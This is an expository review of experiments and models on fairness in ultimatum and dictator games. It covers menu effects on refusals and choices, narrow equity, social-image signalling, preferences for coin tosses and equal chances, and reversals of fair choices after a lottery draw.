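Responders refused (16,4) about as often when the proposer's alternative was (12,8) as when it was (10,10). So the high refusal rate for 8/2 in the four small ultimatum games when 5/5 was available may not depend on the alternative being exactly equal. Falk and Fischbacher's theory predicts similar refusal rates, because in both cases the proposer could have offered more without ending up with less than the responder. The halfway benchmark wrongly predicts more refusals when the alternative is (10,10). It also predicts that adding (4,16) as an option makes (16,4) look far more unkind, but adding it changed the refusal rate by less than 4 points. About 8% to 12% of responders refused (4,16) when a person proposed it, although it would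 have given them £16.

The fair options differed clearly only in how often responders refused them. Nobody refused (10,10) on any menu in either game, while 3% to 6% refused (12,8).

### Does a greedier option make (16,4) acceptable?

With (12,8) as the fair option, adding (18,2) cut refusals of (16,4) from 57% to 48%. When chance made the proposal, refusals fell from 40% to 35%. Both falls were statistically significant. A fixed ranking of allocations can't explain either fall, and resentment of the proposer can't explain the second, because no proposer had chosen anything. Perhaps an offer of 4 looks better when the alternatives include an offer of 2.

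When the fair option was (10,10), refusals fell by only 2 or 3 points, which could easily be chance. Maus concludes that adding a greedier option makes (16,4) more acceptable only when the fair option is unequal. Galeotti and colleagues similarly found that decoy effects in free bargaining were harder to observe when an equal contract was available.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. After (18,2) was added to the menu with (12,8), about ten fewer people refused (16,4), compared with about three fewer on the menu with (10,10). When chance chose the offers, the falls were about five and two. Maus tests whether each fall differs from zero but not whether the falls differ from each other, and a significant fall and an insignificant one may not differ significantly from each other. Only 40 of the 110 responders always gave the same answer to the same offer, and since no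 menu was repeated unchanged, it is hard to say how much of this inconsistency was carelessness.

### Dictators treated the two fair options alike

The next table shows what people chose as ultimatum proposers and as dictators. Each cell gives three percentages, for people who chose the fair option, the (16,4) option and the added option, in that order.

| Fair option | Added option | Ultimatum proposers | Dictators |
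|---|---|---|---|
| (12,8) | none | 79 / 21 / – | 54 / 46 / – |
| (12,8) | (18,2) | 69 / 15 / 15 | 45 / 16 / 38 |
| (12,8) | (4,16) | 79 / 15 / 5 | 52 / 47 / 1 |
| (10,10) | none | 80 / 20 / – | 53 / 47 / – |
| (10,10) | (18,2) | 78 / 11 / 11 | 46 / 12 / 42 |
| (10,10) | (4,16) | 83 / 15 / 2 | 56 / 44 / 0 |

59 dictators chose (12,8) over (16,4), and 58 chose (10,10) over (16,4). The linear Fehr-Schmidt formula predicts no difference, because both choices require β to be above 0.5. If many people had placed an extra value on an exact tie, more dictators should have chosen (10,10), unless something else cancelled the effect. A dislike of inequality that grows faster than the gap could cancel it, because (12,8) would then bother dictators only slightly more than a tie while letting them keep more money.

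Adding (18,2) made (16,4) the middle option but did not draw dictators to it. Of the 51 who had chosen (16,4) over (12,8), 38 switched to (18,2), as did 43 of the 52 who had chosen (16,4) over (10,10). Thirteen dictators left the fair option when it was (12,8) and four moved to it. When it was (10,10), ten left and three moved to it. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, nobody who prefers the fair option to (16,4) should leave it for (16,4) or (18,2). The net shift away from the fair option was small, but it seems to have happened even when that option was an exactly equal split.

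Ultimatum proposers behaved differently depending on which fair option they had. After (18,2) was available, nine of them moved from (12,8) to (16,4) and one moved the other way, a significant difference. When the fair option was (10,10), six moved to (16,4) and five moved the other way. Because the dictators' movements weren't significant, Maus infers that ultimatum proposers expected fewer refusals rather than changing their minds about what they wanted.

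That inference is doubtful. Nine dictators also moved from (12,8) to (16,4), and four moved back, so the two games differ by only three people. Proposers also didn't foresee the change in refusals. On average, they thought 32% of responders would accept (16,4) when the other option was (12,8), and 33% when (18,2) was available too. The true figures were 43% and 52%. But the experimenters didn't pay people for accurate guesses, so the guesses may be careless.

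The menus with (18,2) are also indirectly relevant to the worked example, because they contain two unequal allocations and a fairer one. Of the 60 dictators who passed over (12,8), 18 (30%) chose (16,4) over (18,2), compared with 13 of the 59 (22%) who passed over (10,10). Dictators therefore chose (16,4) less often when the fairer option was an exactly equal split, but the difference is far too small to rely on.

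### Equal in what?

An exactly equal split can attract people only if they recognise it as equal, and that depends on what they are counting. *Equity Concerns are Narrowly Framed* (Exley and Kessler, 2020) reports experiments on this with more than 3,300 people and 81,000 decisions. In the main version, 400 online workers acted as spectators and divided losses between two strangers. Each stranger held small tokens, worth 1 cent, and large tokens, worth 2 cents. The spectator had to take away 80 cents in total, in small tokens in some decisions and large tokens in others.

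In one case, person 1 held 140 small and 70 large tokens, and person 2 held 100 small and 70 large ones. The spectator had three options. Each option had the same effect on the strangers' money whether the spectator was taking small or large tokens.

| Cents taken from persons 1 and 2 | Final money, in cents | Small tokens left, if taking small ones | Large tokens left, if taking large ones | Chose it when taking small tokens | Chose it when taking large tokens |
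|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 60 | (260,180) | 120 and 40 | 60 and 40 | 6–7% | 6–7% |
| 40 and 40 | (240,200) | 100 and 60 | 50 and 50 | 28% | 47% |
| 60 and 20 | (220,220) | 80 and 80 | 40 and 60 | 66% | 47% |

When spectators took small tokens, the option that equalised the money also equalised the small tokens, and two-thirds chose it. When they took large tokens, that option left one person with 40 large tokens and the other with 60, and support for equalising the money fell by 19 percentage points. Exley and Kessler call the preference for equalising only the part being divided "narrow equity".

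Narrow equity sometimes led people to create inequality where there was none. In another case, the strangers started with equal amounts of money, but one held more small tokens and the other more large ones. Between 56% and 58% of spectators took 40 cents from each, which kept the amounts equal. But 28% to 29% evened out the strangers' holdings of the type of token they were taking, which left one stranger with $2.20 and the other with $2.60.

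Across all the cases, spectators were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely to choose an option when it equalised the tokens in view. The amounts of money they compared were the same each time, so a fixed ranking of payoffs can't explain the difference. A preference for the middle option can't explain it either. Taking the same amount from both people was always the middle option, but the options were in the same order for both kinds of token, and when the money started out equal, the narrowly equal option was at one end.

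Confusion also seems an unlikely explanation. Spectators had to answer questions about the payoffs correctly before they started. In a later version, Exley and Kessler admitted only people who could work out the value of a mixture of tokens, and the effect was 9 to 13 points. It rose to 18 to 21 points among those who also passed attention checks. If careless answers had caused the effect, it should have been smaller in this group. Narrow equity also persisted when the stakes were five times as high, and when people's choices affected their own payoffs. When the two parts were time and money, people were more likely to equalise time.

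The worked menu treats each payoff as a single amount. But suppose the other person already has 4 from an earlier task. Counting that money, (10,2) leaves the two people with 10 and 6, (8,5) with 8 and 9, and (6,6) with 6 and 10. The split closest to equal is now (8,5), but someone who thinks only about the money being divided will still see (6,6) as the equal split. Fehr and Schmidt's standard of equal payoffs therefore needs a further assumption about which payoffs people compare.

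### Giving exactly half so that others will see it

A person may also choose an exactly equal split because of how it looks to others. In *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, Andreoni and Bernheim (2009) wanted to explain several facts about dictator games together. Typically 20% to 30% of dictators give exactly half, few give slightly less, and hardly anyone gives more. Equal splits also become rarer when dictators are more anonymous.

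They point out that a smooth dislike of inequality can't explain why anyone gives exactly half. Suppose a dictator divides 1 unit, gives x, and has a utility of

U = F(1 − x) + t · G(x − ½)

where F is the value of the money kept, t is how much the dictator cares about fairness, and G is highest when x is exactly a half. As in the Bolton-Ockenfels theory, the dictator should then always keep at least slightly more than half. With squared guilt, for example, even a dictator with β = 5 gives 47.5%. The Fehr-Schmidt formula avoids this problem only because it has a kink exactly at equality, which Andreoni and Bernheim regard as a convenient assumption. The kink also gives no reason for anonymity to matter.

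Their own explanation adds the dictator's desire to be well regarded. F now depends on the dictator's money and on m, which is what an audience infers about t from the gift. Giving more suggests a higher t, so fair-minded people give more than they otherwise would to stand out from selfish ones. This stops working above half, because a larger gift makes the division less fair again, and fair-minded people mind that most. Everyone who is sufficiently fair-minded therefore gives exactly half.

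This also explains why few people give slightly less than half. Someone who gives $9 out of $20 keeps an extra dollar but no longer looks like the people who give $10. If that loss of reputation matters more to them than the dollar, they will give $10 instead.

Andreoni and Bernheim tested the theory by giving dictators a way to hide their choices. They paired 118 students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and gave each dictator $20 to divide. Everyone in the room then learned who the dictators were and how much their partners had received. But with some probability, chance would decide the division instead of the dictator, and the audience couldn't tell when this had happened. For half of the pairs, chance was equally likely to give the recipient $0 or $20, and for the others, $1 or $19. Dictators chose only when they knew their decision would count, so the probability of a chance division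 didn't affect the money at stake.

When chance never decided the outcome, 57% of dictators in the $0 group and 69% in the $1 group gave exactly $10. The table shows what happened in the $1 group as chance became more likely to decide.

| | Chance never decides | Chance decides 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Gave exactly $10 | 69% | 34% |
| Gave exactly $1 | 3% | 48% |
| Gave nothing | 17% | 10% |

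A gift of $1 is an odd choice for anyone who cares only about money and fairness, and nobody in the $0 group made it. The new cluster in that group formed at $0 instead. The dictators could choose the same divisions throughout, so half of the equal split's appeal in the $1 group depended on what others could infer. The remaining third of dictators kept giving half even when they had a good excuse not to.

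### Does signalling explain the other results?

The signalling theory explains Güth and colleagues' result less well. In the theory, dictators cluster at exactly half because they can choose any amount and none looks fairer than half. When there are only two options, choosing the fairer one separates fair-minded people from selfish ones even if it isn't exactly equal. Replacing (10,10) with (12,8) also cuts the cost of passing up (16,4) by a third, but under squared guilt it cuts the gain in fairness by only a ninth. The theory therefore tends to predict more fair choices when the fair option is slightly unequal. Güth and colleagues found fewer, and in Maus's dictator games the number hardly changed. However, Andreoni and Bernheim designed the theory for dictators, whose choices can't be refused, and Maus's dictators had little audience to impress.

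The theory better explains why some dictators abandon the fair option when (18,2) is added. The most selfish dictators move to (18,2), so those who still choose (16,4) look better than before. Some people who had chosen the fair option to protect their image are then willing to take (16,4). This should happen whether or not the fair option is exactly equal, and dictators shifted similarly in both cases.

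Narrow equity is harder to explain as a signal. Spectators give up no money to be fair, so everyone who wants to look fair should equalise the strangers' money. More than a quarter equalised the tokens instead. They might still be trying to impress an audience, but only if they expect the audience to count tokens too. The signalling theory also assumes that people agree on the fairest division without explaining how they come to agree. Andreoni and Bernheim, who proposed the theory, acknowledge that it doesn't explain why an unattractive lottery made dictators less generous.

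In the worked menu, signalling predicts that adding (6,6) will push some people towards (10,2). Suppose the values of t are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a chooser's utility is

own payoff − t · gap + 2 · (average t of the people who make the same choice)

When only (10,2) and (8,5) are available, 20% choose (10,2) and 80% choose (8,5). Adding (6,6) attracts the most fair-minded people, so choosing (8,5) no longer looks as good. The share choosing (10,2) rises to 31%, which breaks Regularity, while 13% choose (8,5) and 56% choose (6,6). If nobody can see the choice and the last term disappears, 40% choose (10,2) whether or not (6,6) is available.

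## When the balanced option is a coin flip

Every equal option so far has paid both people the same amount for certain, but an option can also give them equal chances. If a dictator tosses a fair coin to decide between (10,0) and (0,10), each person gets 5 on average, as with (5,5), but one ends up with 10 and the other with nothing. Whether a coin toss can be the balanced option on a menu therefore depends on whether people judge its fairness before or after the toss.

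### Fairness before and after the toss

Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2012), in *Dictating the Risk*, recount an example from the economist Mark Machina. A mother has two children and one treat that she can't divide. She may not mind which child gets it but still prefer to toss a coin. Expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, can't explain this preference. Under that theory, a lottery is worth the average of what its outcomes are worth, so tossing a coin would be worth no more to her than giving the treat to either child.

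There are two simple ways to apply a utility function such as Fehr and Schmidt's to a lottery. If u is the utility function and E stands for an average over the possible results, they are:

Judged after the toss: E[u(own payoff, other's payoff)]

Judged before the toss: u(E[own payoff], E[other's payoff])

Brock and colleagues think that Fehr and Schmidt had the judgement after the toss in mind. In 2013 Kota Saito proposed a model that adds the two together:

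W = δ · (utility judged before) + (1 − δ) · (utility judged after)

The weight δ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a person cares about equal chances as opposed to equal results.

For a dictator with α = 1 and β = 0.6, keeping everything is worth 10 − 0.6 × 10 = 4, and giving everything away is worth 0 − 10 = −10.

| Option | Judged before the toss | Judged after the toss | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
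| Keep everything, (10,0) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a fair coin between (10,0) and (0,10) | 5 | −3 | 8δ − 3 |
| Split equally, (5,5) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The coin flip beats keeping everything only if 8δ − 3 is above 4, so δ must be above 7/8. It never beats (5,5), and it ties with it only if δ is 1.

For other values of α and β, the dictator prefers the coin to keeping everything if

δ > (1 + α − β) / (α + β)

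A more envious dictator needs a higher δ to prefer the coin, because it may land on (0,10). With α = 4 and β = 0.6, the threshold is about 0.96. The threshold is below 1 only when β is above 1/2, so only dictators who would choose an equal split if they could might want the coin. Once (5,5) is available, they all take it, so no dictator in this model chooses the coin.

If a fair coin between (10,2) and (2,10) replaces (6,6) on the worked menu, each person still gets 6 on average. By the same formula, the dictator with α = 1 and β = 0.6 values (8,5) at 6.2 and the coin at no more than 6, so they prefer (8,5). If β is 0.8 instead, (8,5) is worth 5.6, and the dictator takes the coin if δ is above about 0.94. The coin doesn't change how the dictator ranks (10,2) against (8,5) in either case, because the value of each option doesn't depend on the rest of the menu. Saito's model is still a fixed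 ranking, but it ranks lotteries instead of payoffs.

### Who wants to toss a coin?

Sandroni, Ludwig and Kircher (2013), in *On the Difference between Social and Private Goods*, gave people three options: keep more money, keep less so that another participant gets more, or toss a coin between the two. Of these participants, 28% chose the coin, as many as chose the generous option. Other participants could have more money, less money and a coffee mug, or a coin toss between the two. Only 6% of them chose the coin.

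About as many people chose the coin when randomising cost them money as when it was free, so they probably weren't tossing it just to settle a choice between keeping and giving that they were indifferent about. The results were also similar when the recipient was a charity that knew nothing about the choice, so people didn't choose the coin only to look good to the recipient. Sandroni and colleagues suggest that some people may use a coin to reach a middle point that the menu doesn't offer. If so, the coin should no longer appeal to them once the menu includes that middle point, as Saito's model predicts.

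Choosing the coin violates expected utility theory. It doesn't violate condition alpha, because a person can consistently rank the coin first, keeping second, and giving third. A choice among all three options doesn't show what the people who took the coin would have chosen without it.

Brock and colleagues studied how people share chances as well as money. They put 152 University of Maryland students in pairs, and each dictator divided 100 tokens in six games. One was the ordinary dictator game. In others, the dictator used the tokens to raise the recipient's chance of a prize, or to divide the chances of a single prize between the two people. A given transfer led to the same average payoffs in every game, so a dictator who judged fairness only before the draw would have given the same amount throughout. A dictator who judged it only afterwards would have given nothing when there was a single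 prize, since one of the two had to end up with nothing. With α = 1 and β = 0.6, such a dictator loses 1.4 in utility for every 10 percentage points of the chance they give away.

Both predictions were wrong. Dictators generally gave less when the recipient got only a chance of money, but most of those who gave in the ordinary game also cared about equal chances. The more a dictator gave in the ordinary game, the more likely they were to equalise chances in the other games. A weighted sum of the two judgements fits this pattern better than either judgement alone.

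### Choosing probabilities from four menus

Filiz-Ozbay, Ozbay and Vu test more directly whether dictators stop randomising when they can choose an equal split. In their probabilistic dictator game, dictators choose the probability of each allocation on a menu. The largest of the four menus had (0,10), (5,5) and (10,0), and the other three each had two of these.

With Fehr and Schmidt's utility function, Saito's model predicts that dictators randomise on only one of the four menus, the one with just (0,10) and (10,0). Dictators with β above 1/2 choose (5,5) outright whenever it is available, while those with β below 1/2 choose (10,0) outright whenever it is available and (5,5) over (0,10). But Hashidate and Yoshihara report that only about 17% of dictators chose a single allocation outright on all four menus. On the full menu, even though an equal split was available, 44% put some weight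 on all three allocations, including (0,10), which is unequal and leaves the dictator with nothing.

They also report how many dictators each kind of model can explain:

| Model | Dictators it can explain |
|---|---|
| Saito's weighted sum | 27% |
| Epstein and Segal's model, in which welfare is a quadratic function of the two people's utilities | 41% |
| Any model that implies Regularity, including all random utility models | At most 58% |
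| Perturbed utility with a different cost function for each menu | 79% |

In a perturbed utility model, a person chooses the probability of picking each option by weighing the payoffs against a penalty for being too certain. If the penalty function is the same on every menu, the model implies Regularity, so it fails for the 42% of dictators who violated it. Letting the function differ across menus makes the model fit most dictators, but mainly because it then rules out very little.

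Adding (10,0) or (0,10) to the menu could also have caused violations, so the 42% doesn't show that adding (5,5) changed how dictators ranked those two options. A violation of Regularity is also weaker evidence against fixed tastes when people choose the probabilities themselves. Suppose a dictator facing (5,5) and (10,0) puts 80% on (5,5) and 20% on (10,0). Once (0,10) is available, the dictator puts 30% on (5,5), 40% on (10,0) and 30% on (0,10). The probability of (10,0) has doubled, which violates Regularity. But the dictator may have liked this mixture best all along and couldn't choose it until (0,10) was added.

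By contrast, a dictator who gives (0,10) no weight but still moves from 20% to 40% on (10,0) has violated condition alpha, because that mixture was available on the smaller menu. Carelessness matters most in this case, because the weights on (5,5) and (10,0) add up to 100% both times, so any change raises one of them and counts as a violation. Some of the 42% may therefore be people who didn't remember exactly what they had chosen before.

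### A cost that depends on the most generous option

In their model of November 2026, Hashidate and Yoshihara let the cost vary from menu to menu, but only in one way. The dictator cares only about their own payoff but finds it costly to commit to a single allocation. How costly depends on the "normative ceiling", which is the best option on the menu by the dictator's own norm. That may be the most generous option or the fairest one. The dictator chooses a probability p for each allocation to maximise the sum, over the whole menu, of

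own payoff · p − c(p, ceiling)

The cost c curves more sharply when the ceiling is higher, which makes the probabilities less sensitive to payoffs. In the main example, the ceiling is the most that the recipient could get, and the probability of each allocation is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(own payoff − λ)/T)), where T = e^(ceiling/5)

The number λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. T works like a temperature, so the dictator's own payoff matters less when T is higher. T is about 2.7 when the recipient could get at most 5, and about 7.4 when the recipient could get 10.

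The table shows the model's probabilities for the same four menus. They are calculated from illustrative numbers, not from observed choices.

| Menu | (10,0) | (5,5) | (0,10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10,0) and (5,5) | 0.715 | 0.285 | – |
| (10,0) and (0,10) | 0.663 | – | 0.337 |
| (5,5) and (0,10) | – | 0.584 | 0.416 |
| All three | 0.483 | 0.322 | 0.195 |

When (0,10) joins (10,0) and (5,5), the probability of (5,5) rises from 0.285 to 0.322, which violates Regularity. Adding (0,10) raises the ceiling, the most the recipient can get, from 5 to 10. The dictator's own payoff then matters less, so the probabilities move closer together, which favors allocations that were unlikely before. Hashidate and Yoshihara prove that adding an allocation can raise the probability of an existing one only if the new one raises the ceiling, and that the probability of the most selfish allocation never rises.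 In this example, an allocation's probability rises only if it was below about 0.345.

Adding the equal split to the two extremes doesn't change T, because (0,10) already sets the ceiling at 10. The probability of (10,0) falls from 0.663 to 0.483 and that of (0,10) from 0.337 to 0.195, so Regularity holds. But the selfish allocation goes from about twice as likely as the generous one to about two and a half times as likely.

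This result depends on the dictator's norm. If the dictator thinks an equal split is better than giving everything away, (5,5) sets the ceiling, and adding it to the extremes can violate Regularity, but only by making (0,10) more likely. For example, if T rose from 2.7 to 7.4 when (5,5) was added, the probability of (0,10) would rise from 0.137 to 0.195. It would be strange if a fair option made people more likely to give everything away, so this would be a good test of the model. With the same norm, adding (0,10) to the other two can't violate Regularity. An experimenter could therefore infer a dictator's norm from which added option leads to violations.

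In the worked menu, (6,6) is both the most generous option and the most equal one, so adding it raises the ceiling under either norm. In the model, this can make (8,5) more likely to be chosen, but never (10,2), which rules out the kind of reversal towards the selfish option that the signalling theory and the square-root cost of shame predict. Whether (8,5) gains depends on the numbers. With the formula above, adding (6,6) raises T only from 2.7 to 3.3. The probability of (10,2) falls from 59% to 47% and that of (8,5) from 41% to 32%, so Regularity holds. If T rose from 1 to 5 instead, the probability of (8,5) would rise from 27% to 33%.

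The ceiling resembles the standard in the shame model, but an ashamed dictator would pay to keep a fairer option off the menu, while the dictator in this model only shifts probability among the options. Hashidate and Yoshihara give the example of a charity adding a very large suggested donation to its web page. Hardly anyone chooses it, but the model predicts that more people give the middle amount and fewer give the smallest. Adding a suggestion below the largest one should have no such effect.

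### Telling the explanations apart

A dictator who cares about equal chances can also violate Regularity, but in a different way. Hashidate and Yoshihara model a dictator who likes money, incurs a fixed penalty for certainty and wants an average payoff close to 5. On a menu of (5,5) and (10,0), this dictator can be fair only by choosing (5,5) often, and does so with probability 0.825. When (0,10) is also available, the dictator can balance it against (10,0). The probability of (5,5) falls to 0.331, and that of (10,0) rises from 0.175 to 0.399. So if adding (0,10) makes people more likely to choose (10,0), they probably want equal chances, and if it makes them more likely to choose (5,5), the ceiling is the better explanation. If neither becomes more likely, the test provides little evidence either way, because both models allow that result when the motive is weak.

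Filiz-Ozbay, Ozbay and Vu suggest another reason why behaviour might vary across their menus. A dictator who mixes (5,5) and (10,0) is sure of at least 5, but one who mixes in (0,10) may get nothing. So the menus with the highest maximum payoff for the recipient are also the riskiest for the dictator. To separate these two factors, an experimenter could add (5,10) to a menu of (5,0) and (8,2). This raises the recipient's maximum payoff from 2 to 10, while the dictator still gets at least 5. If the recipient's maximum payoff matters, dictators may choose (5,0) more often. If only the dictator's risk matters, adding (5,10) should not have this effect.

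The ceiling model has a more basic weakness. In the model, dictators care only about their own payoff, so the most selfish allocation on any menu is always the most likely choice. Hashidate and Yoshihara acknowledge this, and report that most dictators favoured their own payoff on two of the three two-allocation menus. They describe the choice between (5,5) and (10,0) as the borderline case. But most of Andreoni and Bernheim's dictators gave exactly half when nothing could hide their choice. The model also gives every allocation some chance of being chosen, so it can't describe the 17% of dictators who never randomised.

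### Changing the division after the draw

People can also reverse a fair choice when the options stay the same. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which two equally deserving households are entered in a lottery with one prize. Household A already has all ten red tickets, and people divide the other ten tickets, which are blue, between the households. Most give all ten to household B, so that each household has a 50% chance. Then they learn that the winning ticket is blue and may divide the blue tickets again. Most now give each household five.

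Both divisions seem fair when people make them, but together they favour household A, giving it a 75% chance of winning. It wins whenever the winning ticket is red, which happens half the time, and in half the cases when the ticket is blue. In the laboratory experiment, this pair of choices was the most common pattern, and it didn't become less common with experience.

The reversal comes from timing, since the possible ways to divide the ten blue tickets are the same on both occasions. By the second occasion the red tickets have become worthless, so giving B all the blue tickets gives B a 100% chance instead of 50%. Condition alpha applies to menus that differ only in which options are available, so it doesn't apply here. A person who always equalises the remaining chances would make both choices by the same rule.

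Andreoni and colleagues tested whether people were following a rule like that or failing to stick to a plan. Someone who wants each household to have an overall chance of 50% should want to prevent the second division, because it would change that chance. Someone who follows the rule should want to keep the option to divide again. About 40% of participants strictly preferred to commit, and about 30% strictly preferred to stay flexible. The people most likely to switch were also more likely to want flexibility, which fits the rule, although the overall split seems to favour the failed plan. The desire to commit was most common among those least likely to switch, many of whom may have wanted to avoid deciding twice.

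In another test, participants had to say before the draw what they would do if one of their own tickets won, so they could have planned for equal overall chances. Many instead divided the tickets equally at the start and chose to divide them equally again if one of theirs won. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is a stable preference for a simple rule of equal treatment. They note that a society of such people might adopt policies that give everyone an equal chance, then undo them once the winners and losers were known. Possible examples are rules on insurance for people who are already ill and on priority for organ transplants.

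This also makes a coin toss an unstable substitute for an equal split. For the dictator with α = 1 and β = 0.6, if δ is 0.9, tossing the coin is worth 4.2 and keeping everything is worth 4, so the dictator tosses. If the coin lands on (10,0) and the dictator may choose again, the dictator tosses again for the same reason. If (5,5) becomes available only after the coin has landed, the dictator takes it whoever won, since it is worth 5.
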